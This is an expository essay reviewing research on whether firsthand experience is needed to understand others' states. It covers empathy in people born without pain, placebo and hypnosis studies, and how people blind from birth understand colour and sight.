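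Danziger, Prkachin and Willer think that a patient who cannot echo another person's pain in her own body has to make an effort to imagine it, and that empathic patients make that effort. Empathic patients may also know more about pain because they have listened more carefully to other people all their lives. Or people who describe themselves as easily moved may give higher ratings to everything. The patients' ratings were low on average, so anything that raised them would have looked like accuracy. One could test this by checking whether the empathic patients also ranked the clips correctly by the severity of the accident. The lack of a link between empathy and ratings among controls is weaker evidence than it looks, because their ratings varied less, which makes a correlation harder to find.

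Novelli wanted a task that people fail if they lack a particular feeling, and the clips come fairly close. But some of the patients passed without the feeling, so passing would not show that a machine could feel pain.

### Patients in the scanner

Danziger next worked with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron to study what happens in the patients' brains when they see others in pain. They scanned 13 patients and 13 controls (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). The participants looked at photographs, according to a press notice from Inserm, the institute where Danziger worked (*Peut-on partager une douleur que l’on n’a jamais éprouvée ?*, 2009). Some photographs showed a finger caught in a door or struck by a hammer (*La capacité d’empathie active des circuits spécifiques*, Le Quotidien du Médecin), and others showed faces in pain.

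Both groups responded in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, the two areas active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. Danziger, who had not expected this, told Science News (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*) that the team had been looking for "a huge difference between the two groups."

Activity in regions along the midline of the brain, which people use when they think about someone's feelings or point of view, rose with the empathy score only in patients. When patients saw a picture of an injury, the link was with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain. When they saw a face, it was with the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. Danziger takes this as a sign of the extra work that empathic patients do. He said they "can only rely on the emotional regions" and that the process is "far from automatic."

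This finding fits the clip results, but it comes from a very small sample. With 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any correlation that does is likely to be an overestimate. A significant correlation in one group and none in the other also does not establish that the groups differ. If the correlation were 0.6 among 13 patients and zero among 13 controls, the difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier study supports the finding because it found the same contrast in people's judgements, although the condition is so rare that some patients may have taken part in both studies.

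Two other differences suggest that the patients were not simply doing what the controls did. When the insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active, controls were also more physically aroused, but patients were not. And Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* reports that visual areas towards the back of the brain were much less active in patients than in controls when they saw someone in pain. Perhaps the patients were imagining an experience they did not know, as the article suggests, or perhaps a crushed finger does not draw their attention in the same way.

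### What the shared activity means

Many simulation theorists had proposed that observers re-create another person's pain in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex. The idea grew out of the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal makes a movement and when it sees another make the same movement. People who have never felt pain have no experience of it to re-create, yet both areas responded when they saw others in pain. Danziger's team concluded that this activity does not come from the observer's own pain circuits, and suggested that it reflects how unpleasant and important the sight is.

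Defenders of simulation can answer this evidence in several ways. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that patients may activate the same areas by a different route, reasoning their way to an emotional response that controls have immediately. The midline activity and the missing arousal fit this quite well. If this is right, simulation is not necessary for the response, but ordinary people might still simulate. The paper also notes that a brain that has never received pain signals may develop differently, which would make the patients a poor guide to anyone else. This is one reason some researchers temporarily dull pain in ordinary volunteers instead. Finally, the team could not measure the amygdala, a region important for emotion, because nearby bone disturbed the signal, and Danziger concedes that simulation might take place in such a region.

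The pattern analysis by Krishnan et al. gives a different reason to doubt that the shared areas re-create pain. Two states can activate the same area with quite different patterns of activity within it. Krishnan et al. argue that a pattern counts as a marker of pain only if it tracks how much pain people feel, does not respond when they feel none, and works for several kinds of pain. The marker they used for felt pain met these tests for heat, pressure and electric shocks. Across the brain, it had practically no correlation (−0.03) with the pattern that tracked the severity of pictured injuries. They also cite work in which parts of the cingulate cortex that supposedly encode pain became active in people born without it.

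The two studies support a similar conclusion. Danziger's patients showed the shared activity without ever having felt the pain, while Krishnan et al.'s volunteers had felt pain but did not show its brain pattern when they viewed pictures of injuries. Activity in some regions did follow the severity of the pictured injuries, including the posterior cingulate cortex, where the response of Danziger's patients to faces rose with their empathy. Ordinary people may therefore also judge others' pain partly in the way Danziger ascribes to his patients, though perhaps with less reliance on it.

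Brain scans cannot settle whether judging another person's pain depends on the insula. To find out, researchers need to study people with damage to it. If these people judged others' pain less accurately than people with damage elsewhere, the insula must contribute something, but not necessarily a copy of pain. It could just as well alert the observer that something bad is happening, and losing that alert would also make her judgements less accurate. Such evidence would therefore be compatible with Danziger's view.

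Danziger describes better evidence of bodily simulation, from experiments in which researchers used magnetic pulses to test how readily the brain could move a particular hand muscle. When people watched a needle go into the same muscle in someone else's hand, their own muscle became less responsive, and the effect was stronger the more pain they thought the other person felt. A needle in a different muscle or in a tomato had no such effect. So the observer's body seems to react to the exact place of another's injury, but it is not clear that anyone needs this reaction to understand the injury.

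People born without a limb are a useful comparison. *Pain suffering and the self* discusses findings that seeing someone else's corresponding limb injured still activates regions involved in their emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. The researchers concluded that these observers understand the pain by inference. But they have felt pain in the rest of their bodies, so they can start from a hurt foot when they think about a hurt hand, which Danziger's patients cannot do.

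Experience and attitude also change the response. In an experiment that Danziger cites, doctors who practised acupuncture responded much less in these areas to the sight of a needle going into a patient than doctors who did not. In another, men responded less to the pain of someone who had treated them selfishly. Their brains' reward system became active instead, and it was more active in men who wanted revenge more. Automatic simulation would not be so selective. The men presumably knew that the selfish person was in pain, which is further reason not to treat activity in the shared areas as a measure of understanding.

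### What the patients could draw on instead

The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and to being left out by others. Jarrett and Science News both report the suggestion that the patients used emotional pain as a substitute, relating a crushed finger to something that had hurt them emotionally. A person can learn from grief that some states are terrible and that one would do almost anything to end them, but not whether a twisted ankle is worse than a fall on the back. Someone who relied on grief would know that the boxer was suffering but be unsure how much, and the patients' scattered ratings seem to fit this.

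Krishnan et al. found that the brain pattern that tracked the severity of pictured injuries did not correlate with the patterns they had identified for romantic rejection or for unpleasant pictures in general. This counts against the idea that ordinary people understand physical pain by way of emotional pain, since one would then expect some resemblance. Patients born without pain may do it differently, because ordinary volunteers don't need a substitute for physical pain. But a rise in insula activity alone can't show which kind of pain a patient had in mind.

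The patients' successes are compatible with the experience requirement only if grief counts as a kind of pain. But if it does, it is hard to explain why they misjudged the clips. If grief does not count, the most empathic patients are counterexamples, because they estimated pain correctly without ever having felt a state of the relevant kind. This second reading seems more natural, since the requirement appeals to people because they think other kinds of suffering are not enough.

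The patients had also been taught about pain all their lives. A child who cannot feel a burn has to learn from others what burns are, and her parents have far more reason than most to explain them, because her life may depend on it. The woman with the headache, Paul and the 12 patients in Danziger's first study all learned what hurts from people who could feel pain. The finding that someone without pain can learn a great deal about it still stands, because the inference account says they should learn from testimony. But the patients cannot show whether anyone would understand pain in a world where nobody had felt it, and neither can a language model trained on human writing.

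Paul's remark shows that the averages hide people who find this hard. He may be one of the less empathic patients, or he may be more honest about the effort than a questionnaire allows. His complaint is about *showing* empathy, which depends on concern and manners as much as on knowledge. A man who can tell from his friend's face that she is in pain, and who knows how a doctor would treat it, may still not know what expression to show her.

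### Carriers of the R221W mutation

Some people in northern Sweden carry a mutation called R221W in the gene for nerve growth factor, which leaves them with fewer thin pain fibres. Tamasauskas, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *White matter differences in motor and affective-motivational networks of pain-indifferent carriers*, studied 11 people with one copy of the mutation. Such carriers have felt pain all their lives and report that heat becomes painful at the same temperature as it does for other people, but their urge to escape it is weaker and slower. In earlier scans, their insula and mid-cingulate cortex also responded less than usual during a task with painful heat.

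Tamasauskas and colleagues compared the carriers' brain wiring with that of 11 people matched for age, sex and education. The carriers had less dense nerve fibres in the brainstem, including tracts that control movement. The researchers take this as a sign that the carriers' indifference comes from the pathways for action rather than a loss of sensation. This conclusion is tentative because each group had only 11 people, and a scan of brain wiring cannot show whether the difference causes the indifference or results from a lifetime of reacting less.

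The study did not ask the carriers to judge anyone else's pain, but their judgments could help test whether observers simulate pain or infer it. If observers re-create only the unpleasantness of pain, as the weaker form of the simulation account holds, carriers should judge the strength of another person's pain about as well as anyone but underestimate how badly that person wants it to stop. If observers work by inference, carriers should do equally well on both judgments, provided they have heard enough people talk about pain. The people in pain would have to rate both themselves, so that the comparison did not rest on other observers, as it did with the clips.

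Such a study would have to account for the effects these conditions have beyond pain. In *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations*, ten carriers found slow, gentle stroking less pleasant than matched controls did. *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function* describes a similar result in three patients with the sodium-channel form of congenital insensitivity to pain. Eight controls found a slow brush on the forearm more pleasant than a fast one, but the patients did not, although they could tell that the fast brush felt stronger. Three patients are too few to show much about the size of the effect. But a child who gets less comfort from being stroked may grow up relating to other people a little differently, so her own lack of pain may not be the only reason if she later misjudges theirs.

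## Whether having had an experience makes people better judges of it

Unlike the patients born without pain, most people who judge another person's pain have felt plenty of their own. People commonly assume that this helps, as did the woman in Tehran who doubted that childless staff understood labour. Researchers have tested the idea by changing what observers feel while they judge, and by comparing people who have been through something, such as childbirth or bullying, with people who have not. These methods test different claims. Dulling a volunteer's pain for an hour can show whether people consult their present feelings when they judge, but not whether they need a history of such feelings, because the volunteer still has a lifetime of pain to remember.

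### Dulling the observer's own pain

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used the placebo effect, in which a dummy medicine relieves pain because the person expects it to. They gave each participant electric shocks to find one level that felt extremely painful but bearable and another that was painless. A doctor then gave half of the participants a pill, which she described as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. These participants then received four more shocks that they believed were at the extremely painful level. The experimenters had secretly turned the current down to make the pill seem to work.

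In the scanner, an arrow showed participants whether the next shock was for them or for another person sitting beside the scanner, and its colour showed whether the shock would hurt. Unknown to participants, the other person worked for the researchers and never received a shock. Participants knew that she had taken no pill.

The 49 people in the placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful than the 53 controls did, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.79. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The placebo group also rated the other person's shocks as less painful (0.52) and less unpleasant to witness (0.44). An effect of 0.52 means a typical member of the placebo group gave a lower rating than about 70% of the controls. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also responded less in the placebo group, by similar amounts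 for participants' own shocks (0.46) and the other person's (0.40).

In a second experiment, 50 other volunteers went through the placebo procedure, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. The placebo effect on pain depends partly on these opioids. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings for their own pain (0.62), for the other person's pain (0.70) and for how unpleasant it was to witness (0.63).

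In these experiments, the pill changed the participants' estimates of another person's pain and how much it upset them. The experiments could not measure accuracy, because the other person was not in pain. But the other person had not taken a pill, so a good judge would have ignored the effects of her own. The participants evidently did not, and in this sense their own experience misled them.

Rütgen and colleagues conclude that empathy for pain is grounded in one's own pain, as the simulation account holds. But the inference account can also explain the ratings. The participants had just felt the same kind of shock, and it seemed mild, so they may have inferred that it was fairly mild for the other person too, without correcting enough for the pill. The naltrexone result fits both explanations, because the drug also restored the participants' own pain. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that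 its effect on empathy may have been indirect. They also dropped ten people from the placebo group because the pill had not worked on them, but nobody from the control group for a comparable reason. People who respond to placebos may be more suggestible in general, and so more likely to give the ratings they think an experimenter expects.

### A numb hand and a picture of a hand

*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* uses hypnosis instead of dummy pills. A doctor hypnotised volunteers in the scanner and suggested that their right hand was numb, as if it had been lying in snow. Heat then had to be 1.3°C hotter on average before they reported pain. The volunteers looked at photographs of hands, some cut by a scalpel and others holding one, and pressed a button whenever they saw a left hand. Without hypnosis, the 17 volunteers with usable data responded more strongly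 to the injured hands in the anterior insula, the amygdala and several other regions. When the volunteers were hypnotised, the researchers could no longer detect this response in the pain regions, although the volunteers' brains still responded to unexpected pictures, such as other body parts.

The researchers collected no ratings, to avoid disturbing the hypnosis, so the study cannot show whether the volunteers' estimates changed. Several volunteers said afterwards that the pictures had upset them less. The unexpected pictures had no emotional content, so the study cannot rule out that hypnosis calmed the volunteers' response to anything unpleasant, not only to pain.

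The paper also disputes the conclusion Krishnan et al. drew from pictures of injuries. They asked volunteers to imagine the injuries happening to themselves, which may have encouraged deliberate perspective-taking. The hypnosis volunteers only had to look out for left hands, and in 11 of them a pattern analysis found similar insula activity for felt heat and pictured injuries. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the overlap depends partly on what researchers ask people to do.

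*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) tested whether numbing one hand changes how people see injuries to the same hand in others. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They put a dummy painkilling gel on the right hand of 45 volunteers and a gel described as inactive on the left, and secretly weakened some shocks to the right hand to make the painkiller convincing. On a scale from 0 to 8, volunteers rated painful shocks to the right hand 1.6 points less painful than shocks to the left, a large effect size of 1.42.

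The volunteers then looked at pictures of other people hurting their hands in everyday accidents. If observers draw on the feeling in their own hand, injured right hands should have seemed less painful than left ones. But the average ratings were 5.42 for right hands and 5.38 for left hands (*d* = 0.03). Given the margin of error, the gel could have lowered the ratings by at most about 0.16 points, a tenth of the drop in the volunteers' own pain. In a further analysis, the data were about eight times more likely if the gel had no effect on these ratings than if it lowered them. Injured right hands were also no less unpleasant to look at (*d* = 0.09, opposite to the predicted direction), and the insula responded slightly more to them.

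This conflicts with the 2015 result less than it may seem to. Rütgen and colleagues compared people who had taken a pill with people who had not, whereas Hartmann and colleagues compared two hands of the same person. If the gel had made volunteers less sensitive to others' pain in general, the ratings for both hands would have fallen together and the comparison would not have shown it. There are signs that this happened. In an earlier task with live shocks, the same 45 volunteers gave lower ratings to another person's pain whichever hand received the shock. They also found the pictures of accidents less unpleasant (4.1 against 5.1) than 38 people who rated the same pictures without any gel. But this comparison was not part of the registered plan, and the 38 people did the task online with a larger set of pictures. The two groups' estimates of how much the accidents hurt did not differ.

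The tasks also gave people different information. In the 2015 study, participants saw a coloured signal and a photograph of a face, and the shock they had felt themselves was probably their best clue to how much it hurt. A picture of an accident shows what happened to the hand, and a volunteer can judge it from years of bumps and cuts, so the numbness of her own hand is less relevant. Even so, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced picture viewers' activity in the posterior insula, a region involved in the sensory side of pain. It also argues that earlier placebo studies missed such sensory effects because they used abstract signals.

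Expectations may explain some of the 2015 result. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 volunteers naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers believed both pills only improved the brain scan, so they had no reason to expect more or less pain. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would increase pain, but on naltrexone the volunteers rated their own shocks as less painful (*d* = 0.43) and another person's shocks as less unpleasant to witness (0.36). Their estimates of the other person's pain fell less (0.21), and that drop could easily be due to chance.

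Braunstein and colleagues suggest that participants' own pain affects how they feel about another's pain, while the lower estimates in 2015 came partly from what participants believed about the painkiller. This is plausible, but the study was too small to reliably detect an effect below about 0.43, so it cannot show that the estimates stayed the same. The researchers also point out that all the placebo studies come from their own laboratory and nobody else has replicated them, although another group found a similar reduction in empathy with the real painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). In 2022 the Vienna laboratory reported that placebo pain relief also reduces costly helping to lower another person's pain, which is better evidence about concern than a rating of unpleasantness.

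### Having been through the same thing

Hodges and colleagues (2010) compared how well women who had given birth and women who had not could judge what mothers had felt. The women who had given birth were no more accurate, according to *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020). Israelashvili and colleagues describe the sample as relatively small and note that the study set no criteria for accuracy in advance, so it could have missed a modest advantage. But even a modest advantage would be much smaller than the woman in Tehran assumed.

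Experience did seem to affect concern. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, cite several studies, including Hodges's, in which people who had been through a distressing event were more sympathetic to others facing it. In one, people who had acne when they were younger felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne. In another, people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused.

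Israelashvili and colleagues expected that similar experience would also make people more *accurate*. They ran four studies with 803 participants in total. In one of them, 207 Americans watched videos of four young women, each talking about something upsetting that had happened to her, such as a fight with a parent or signs that her partner was cheating. Participants rated how strongly each woman had felt ten emotions, including anger, worry and guilt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. This comparison measures recognising and estimating together. Participants also rated how familiar the experience was to them.

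The more familiar the experience, the less accurate participants were. The other three studies found the same, including two preregistered studies that used new videos. Asking participants to rate how they would have felt in the woman's place made them even less accurate. This would be expected if people partly read their own experiences into hers. For example, a man who was furious when his partner cheated may see fury in a woman who was mostly confused and embarrassed.

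Distress also seems to play a part. Participants who had been through something similar were more upset after watching, which partly explained their lower accuracy. According to Cognition Today, a psychology blog, they also felt more concern for the woman, and concern increased accuracy. So having had a similar experience may help observers who focus on the speaker but hinder those who are overwhelmed by their own memories.

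Researchers can't randomly assign people to have been cheated on, so some other difference between participants may explain the result. People who easily see themselves in others' stories may call an experience familiar and also judge it carelessly. The familiarity was also mostly slight. In the study with 207 Americans, the average rating was 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 6, so this is weak evidence about people who have been through nearly the same thing. The rating also counted the experiences of people the participant knew. In the two registered studies, participants reported only their own experience, and the result did not change.

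Information seems to improve accuracy. Israelashvili and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged others' feelings from their faces more accurately when they knew more about what had caused those feelings. They also cite an experiment in which people told to take another person's perspective spent longer on their judgements but were no more accurate. These findings fit the inference account well. A listener who has been through a divorce may know which questions to ask, but she still needs the other person's answers to judge their feelings accurately.

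### Judging someone who has not coped

The studies in which experience increased sympathy mostly concerned people who were still going through an ordeal. Ruttan and colleagues asked what happens when the other person fails to cope. They give the example of an employee going through a painful divorce who needs time off and has to ask one of two supervisors, only one of whom has been divorced. Most people would go to the divorced supervisor, which Ruttan and colleagues think could be a mistake.

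Researchers approached people at a "polar plunge" in the Chicago area, where participants jump into icy water in March. They randomly assigned people to answer questions either before jumping or within a week afterwards. Everyone read about Pat, who had signed up for a plunge, waited in the cold in his swimming trunks and left without jumping. Participants who had already jumped judged him more harshly. But those who answered beforehand were waiting to jump themselves, and dread may have made them more sympathetic to Pat, so having jumped may not fully explain the difference.

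The second study dealt better with this problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to different stages of a tiring exam and asked them about someone who had done badly. People who had finished the exam judged that person more harshly than people who had not started it or were still in the middle of it. So the harshness cannot come merely from knowing what the exam involves, because people halfway through it know that too.

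Ruttan and colleagues attribute the harshness to people forgetting how bad a hardship felt while knowing that they got through it, which makes it look easier than it was. In the third study, people who had endured an event did see it as less difficult to overcome. In the fourth, people who had endured the event judged someone who managed to endure it more favourably than people with no experience did, and someone who failed less favourably.

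These studies mainly measured concern and estimates of difficulty. Nobody checked whether the experienced judges read the other person's feelings correctly. The studies also looked at people who had come through an experience. People who were broken by it might react quite differently, because they have no memory of having managed. The doctor in Tehran who said that giving birth had made her more patient may well have been right about the groans, but she might have less patience with a woman who gives up and begs for a caesarean.

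Most people do not expect this. In the fifth study, participants thought those who had endured an event would be the most forgiving of others who failed. Quartz's *The science of empathy* describes one version of the question, in which participants overwhelmingly expected a teacher who had been bullied to be more compassionate to a bullied student than one who had not. So a shared experience gives other people confidence in an adviser, whether or not it makes the adviser kinder. Livne‐Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo (2024), in *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers*, report a similar effect for distress at work.

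### Being in the state while judging it

People who have been through a divorce can forget how bad it was because of what psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap, which the economist George Loewenstein described. People who are calm, rested and free of pain ("cold") underestimate how much a strong feeling ("hot") affects what people do. As Ruttan and colleagues explain, a person can remember what caused a feeling and how it ranked against others, but cannot bring the feeling back at will. A divorced woman may know that the divorce was the worst time of her life, yet feel fairly calm when she thinks of it now, and judge how hard it was by that calm.

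Between 2007 and 2011, Loran Nordgren and various colleagues studied the gap for fatigue, hunger and pain by comparing the judgments of people in a mild version of a state with those of people who were not in it. Dieters who are not hungry, for example, underestimate how much hunger will affect what they choose to eat. Nearly everyone in such studies has been hungry, tired and in pain before, so past experience does not seem to stop people's estimates from changing with their current state. A doctor who has had kidney stones may need to be in mild pain, such as from a stiff back, to remember how much pain takes over a person's mind.

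However, someone in pain may overrate the pain of everyone she meets, including people who are comfortable, just as the placebo group underrated the pain of a person who had taken no painkiller. Being in a state helps people judge it on average, because people outside it tend to guess too low, but it gives them no information about the particular person they are judging.

Repetition can mislead people as well. Ruttan and colleagues describe experiments by Campbell and others in which people heard the same joke several times and then predicted how funny others would find it. They guessed too low because they did not allow for how much their own amusement had faded. Unlike most of the evidence on shared hardship, these experiments show a loss of accuracy, because the researchers could compare the predictions with what first-time listeners thought. Something similar may happen to midwives, which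 would fit the finding by Williams and colleagues that midwives with more years in the job gave lower estimates of labour pain.

If a mild dose of pain sharpens people's estimates, people who live with severe pain might be the best judges. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal cord injury with 15 healthy people. The injuries had paralysed the patients' legs but left normal movement and feeling in their hands and arms. Participants saw pictures of a hand touched by a needle or a cotton bud, and pressed a key as quickly as they could to say whether this was painful.

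Both groups were equally accurate, at about 96%. But patients took longer than the healthy group to classify the needle pictures (942 milliseconds against 790), while both groups took about the same time on the cotton buds. Galli and colleagues read the delay as a weaker reaction to another person's pain. It could also mean that patients had a different standard for what counts as painful. Someone who rates her own pain as 6 out of 10 for unpleasantness, as the average patient did, may hesitate over whether a needle prick is painful, even if she is just as concerned for the other person.

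The patients also scored lower on a standard empathy questionnaire (55 against 68), mainly on the items about sympathy and taking another's point of view. Patients who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months reported less sympathy for others (a correlation of about −0.6). Galli and colleagues suggest that lasting pain draws people's attention to threats to themselves, leaving less for others.

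This evidence is weak. The correlation comes from 15 people and is one of many that the researchers calculated. Unhappiness could also make people rate their pain as worse and themselves as less sympathetic. And since every patient had both a spinal cord injury and chronic pain while the healthy group had neither, the effects of pain cannot be separated from those of paralysis or of a changed life. In a 2019 study by Guadagni and others, people with spinal cord injuries scored higher than controls on taking another's point of view. Galli and colleagues note that this study did not consider chronic pain. Pain may explain the conflict, as they suggest, but showing this would require a group of patients with spinal cord injuries but no chronic pain.

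### What experience adds to each ability

The case for requiring experience is weakest for recognising a state. Experience is not necessary, as Danziger's patients showed with faces, and there is little sign that it helps. In Hodges's study, women who had given birth had no detectable advantage. Familiarity with a particular kind of upset may even get in the way, though the studies that found this mostly involved experiences that were only loosely similar.

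*Estimating* is more complicated. Danziger's study of patients suggests that experience helps with unfamiliar cases but is not necessary, and the emergency nurses' underrating of their patients' pain suggests that it is not sufficient. Experience also biases people towards their own case. Observers whose own pain is currently low tend to guess low, and so do those who have recovered from the same hardship. People might correct these biases more easily if they knew about them, but Ruttan's fifth study suggests that most are unaware of them.

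There is less evidence on *explaining and predicting*. A woman who has been divorced knows things that are hard to guess, such as how long the paperwork takes or which evenings are worst, and a friend can learn them by listening to her. But people who have come through a hardship misjudge how well others will cope with it, because they remember it as easier to get through than it was.

*Knowing what it is like* is the ability that seems to require experience, either of the state itself or of something close to it, as with Hume's missing shade of blue. But having had the experience may not be enough for long. If Loewenstein is right, a woman who had a baby ten years ago still knows that labour was worse than her broken wrist but can no longer call up how it felt. Knowing what pain is like therefore seems to fade, and to come back in part when something hurts, though defenders of the experience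 requirement tend to treat it as something one either has or lacks.

People can feel *concern* for someone without having had the same experience. Having had it often increases their concern for someone who is coping and can reduce it for someone who is not. People in severe pain may also have little concern for others, though the study of spinal cord injury is too small to establish this. Someone choosing a confidant would therefore do better to consider how a person has treated others in trouble than whether that person has had the same trouble.

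## What people blind from birth know about colour and sight

Colour is a harder test than pain of how much a person can learn about an experience from other people's words. Someone born without pain has still known grief and fear, which are also unpleasant, but someone blind from birth has no sensation that could stand in for red. According to Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would make a blind person understand colour. She might learn that marigolds are yellow, but take "yellow" to be the name of a texture.

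Ibn Tufayl, a philosopher in twelfth-century Andalusia, imagined a blind man who knows colours only from descriptions and then gains his sight. The man walks all through his town and finds nothing that contradicts what he believed. Marina Bedny and Rebecca Saxe quote Ibn Tufayl in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*.

### Words for looking and seeing

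In the 1930s some educational psychologists agreed with Locke. They called blind people's use of words for colour and light "verbalism", because they thought the words meant nothing to the speakers. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this view in 1985 with studies of blind preschool children. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these children, a four-year-old called Kelli. She held out her hands when told to look, and hid an object in her pocket when asked to make sure her mother couldn't see it. She also understood that colour was a property of physical things, and that sighted people could perceive it but she could not.

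Kelli evidently knew that her own looking differed from her mother's. The pocket is weak evidence by itself, because a child who thought seeing was a kind of touching might have used it too. Her understanding of colour is stronger evidence, because she knew that touch would never reveal colour.

Landau and Gleitman also asked a blind adult to define twenty verbs connected with sight. She explained "notice" by saying that someone could sit on a rocking chair and "not notice the color of it at all".

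Definitions are hard to compare, so Bedny and colleagues asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs over six to eight hours. The verbs included acts of looking (to peek, to stare), kinds of light (to glow, to flash), touches, sounds and ways of moving. Another 266 sighted people rated some of the pairs online. If blindness changed what the words meant, the blind participants' ratings should have differed from the online ratings more than those of the 22 sighted adults did.

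The researchers found no difference between blind and sighted participants' judgements about verbs of seeing. Both groups distinguished peeking from staring by duration and intensity, and blazing from glowing by brightness. Blind participants agreed with one another about verbs of touch and sound more than sighted participants did.

With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference. The blind participants were also unusually well educated, most commonly holding a master's degree, so the result is better evidence of what blind people can learn from language than of what most of them do learn.

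Blind people's judgements about colour words vary more than their judgements about verbs of looking. On average, they arrange colours much as sighted people do, with red next to orange, orange next to yellow, and so on round to violet. But Bedny and colleagues report that some blind adults reproduce this order while others arrange colours very differently. Perhaps verbs of looking are easier because blind people do similar things with their hands and ears. They can touch something briefly or at length, for example, but nothing they do with their hands or ears is related to something else as orange is to red.

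### The look of animals

Kim and colleagues asked how blind people learn about the appearance of things they have never seen. Blind people may remember descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", in which case they and sighted people should agree most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Or they may work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who hears that a robin is a bird can conclude that it has feathers and wings, even if nobody has described a robin to her. Agreement should then be highest for features that can be inferred from the animal's kind.

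Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The sighted participants also described their piles. To measure how easily they could do so, the researchers used an index of roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the descriptions are the same, which is 1 if everyone uses the same word and 0 if no two people do. They used correlations to measure agreement about the animals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

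| Feature | Ease of putting it into words | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, but blind and sighted people agreed least about it. Sighted participants sorted the animals into neat piles by colour, such as white or pink, while blind participants did not.

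The blind participants' mistakes are better evidence of inference than the correlations are. About half of them thought hippos have fur, and 30% thought elephants do. Probably nobody told them this, but it follows from the rule that land mammals are furry. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. More than half of the blind participants said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted participants said sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

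Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people learn what something looks like mainly by inferring it from the kind of thing it is. Colour is hard to learn this way, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

Kim and colleagues' case against learning from description is less secure. Their index measures how easily sighted people can describe a colour when a researcher asks, not how often they mention it. Speakers have little reason to mention a colour that their listeners take for granted, and a blind child overhears conversations that are mostly between sighted people. Kim and colleagues say they know of no evidence that people talk about animal colours less than about shapes. They also admit they cannot rule out Locke's explanation, that blind people have touched round and long things and so have something to attach a description of shape to. Neither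 objection explains the judgement that hippos are furry.

### Which things have a predictable colour

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, distinguished knowing which colour a thing has from knowing how colours are distributed among things and why. Blind people often do not know an animal's colour, but because this is only the first kind of knowledge, it does not show that they have no real understanding of colour.

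In one study, about 20 blind and 20 sighted adults named the colours of common objects. Every sighted participant said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. The participants then imagined picking two objects of the same type at random, such as two lemons or two cars, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the two were to have the same colour. The two groups' ratings largely agreed.

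The participants' reasoning seems to have gone roughly like this:

1. A lemon gets its colour from the way lemons grow, so two lemons will probably match, whatever colour lemons are.
2. A car gets its colour from a person who chose it. Different buyers like different colours, so two cars may well not match.
3. A stop sign also gets its colour from a person, but the colour helps drivers recognise the sign. Whoever makes stop signs has a reason to keep to one colour, so two of them will match.

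A blind person can take all these steps without knowing that lemons are yellow, but she needs to know that colour is visible from a distance, that it can carry a message and that people prefer some colours to others. She can learn all of this from conversation.

The pattern was specific to colour. When asked whether two people would *use* an object in the same way, both groups rated manufactured things high and natural things low, so they weren't simply treating natural things as more uniform. For real manufactured objects, ratings of colour consistency also rose with how much colour mattered to the object's function, and the correlation was similar in the blind (0.60) and sighted (0.55) groups.

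The researchers then tried invented objects, which nobody could have heard described. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), they told participants to imagine an explorer on a remote island. Blind and sighted people again made much the same judgements. With real objects, blind participants had distinguished natural from manufactured things a little less sharply than sighted participants, but this difference disappeared with invented objects. Sighted people can draw on memories of real objects, such as lemons, but not of invented ones.

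If the old charge of verbalism were right and blind people had only memorised phrases about colour, they would know the colours of familiar things and struggle with new ones. Many of the blind participants showed the reverse pattern. One of them said that polar bears are black because this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The colour is wrong, but giving that explanation requires an understanding of colour.

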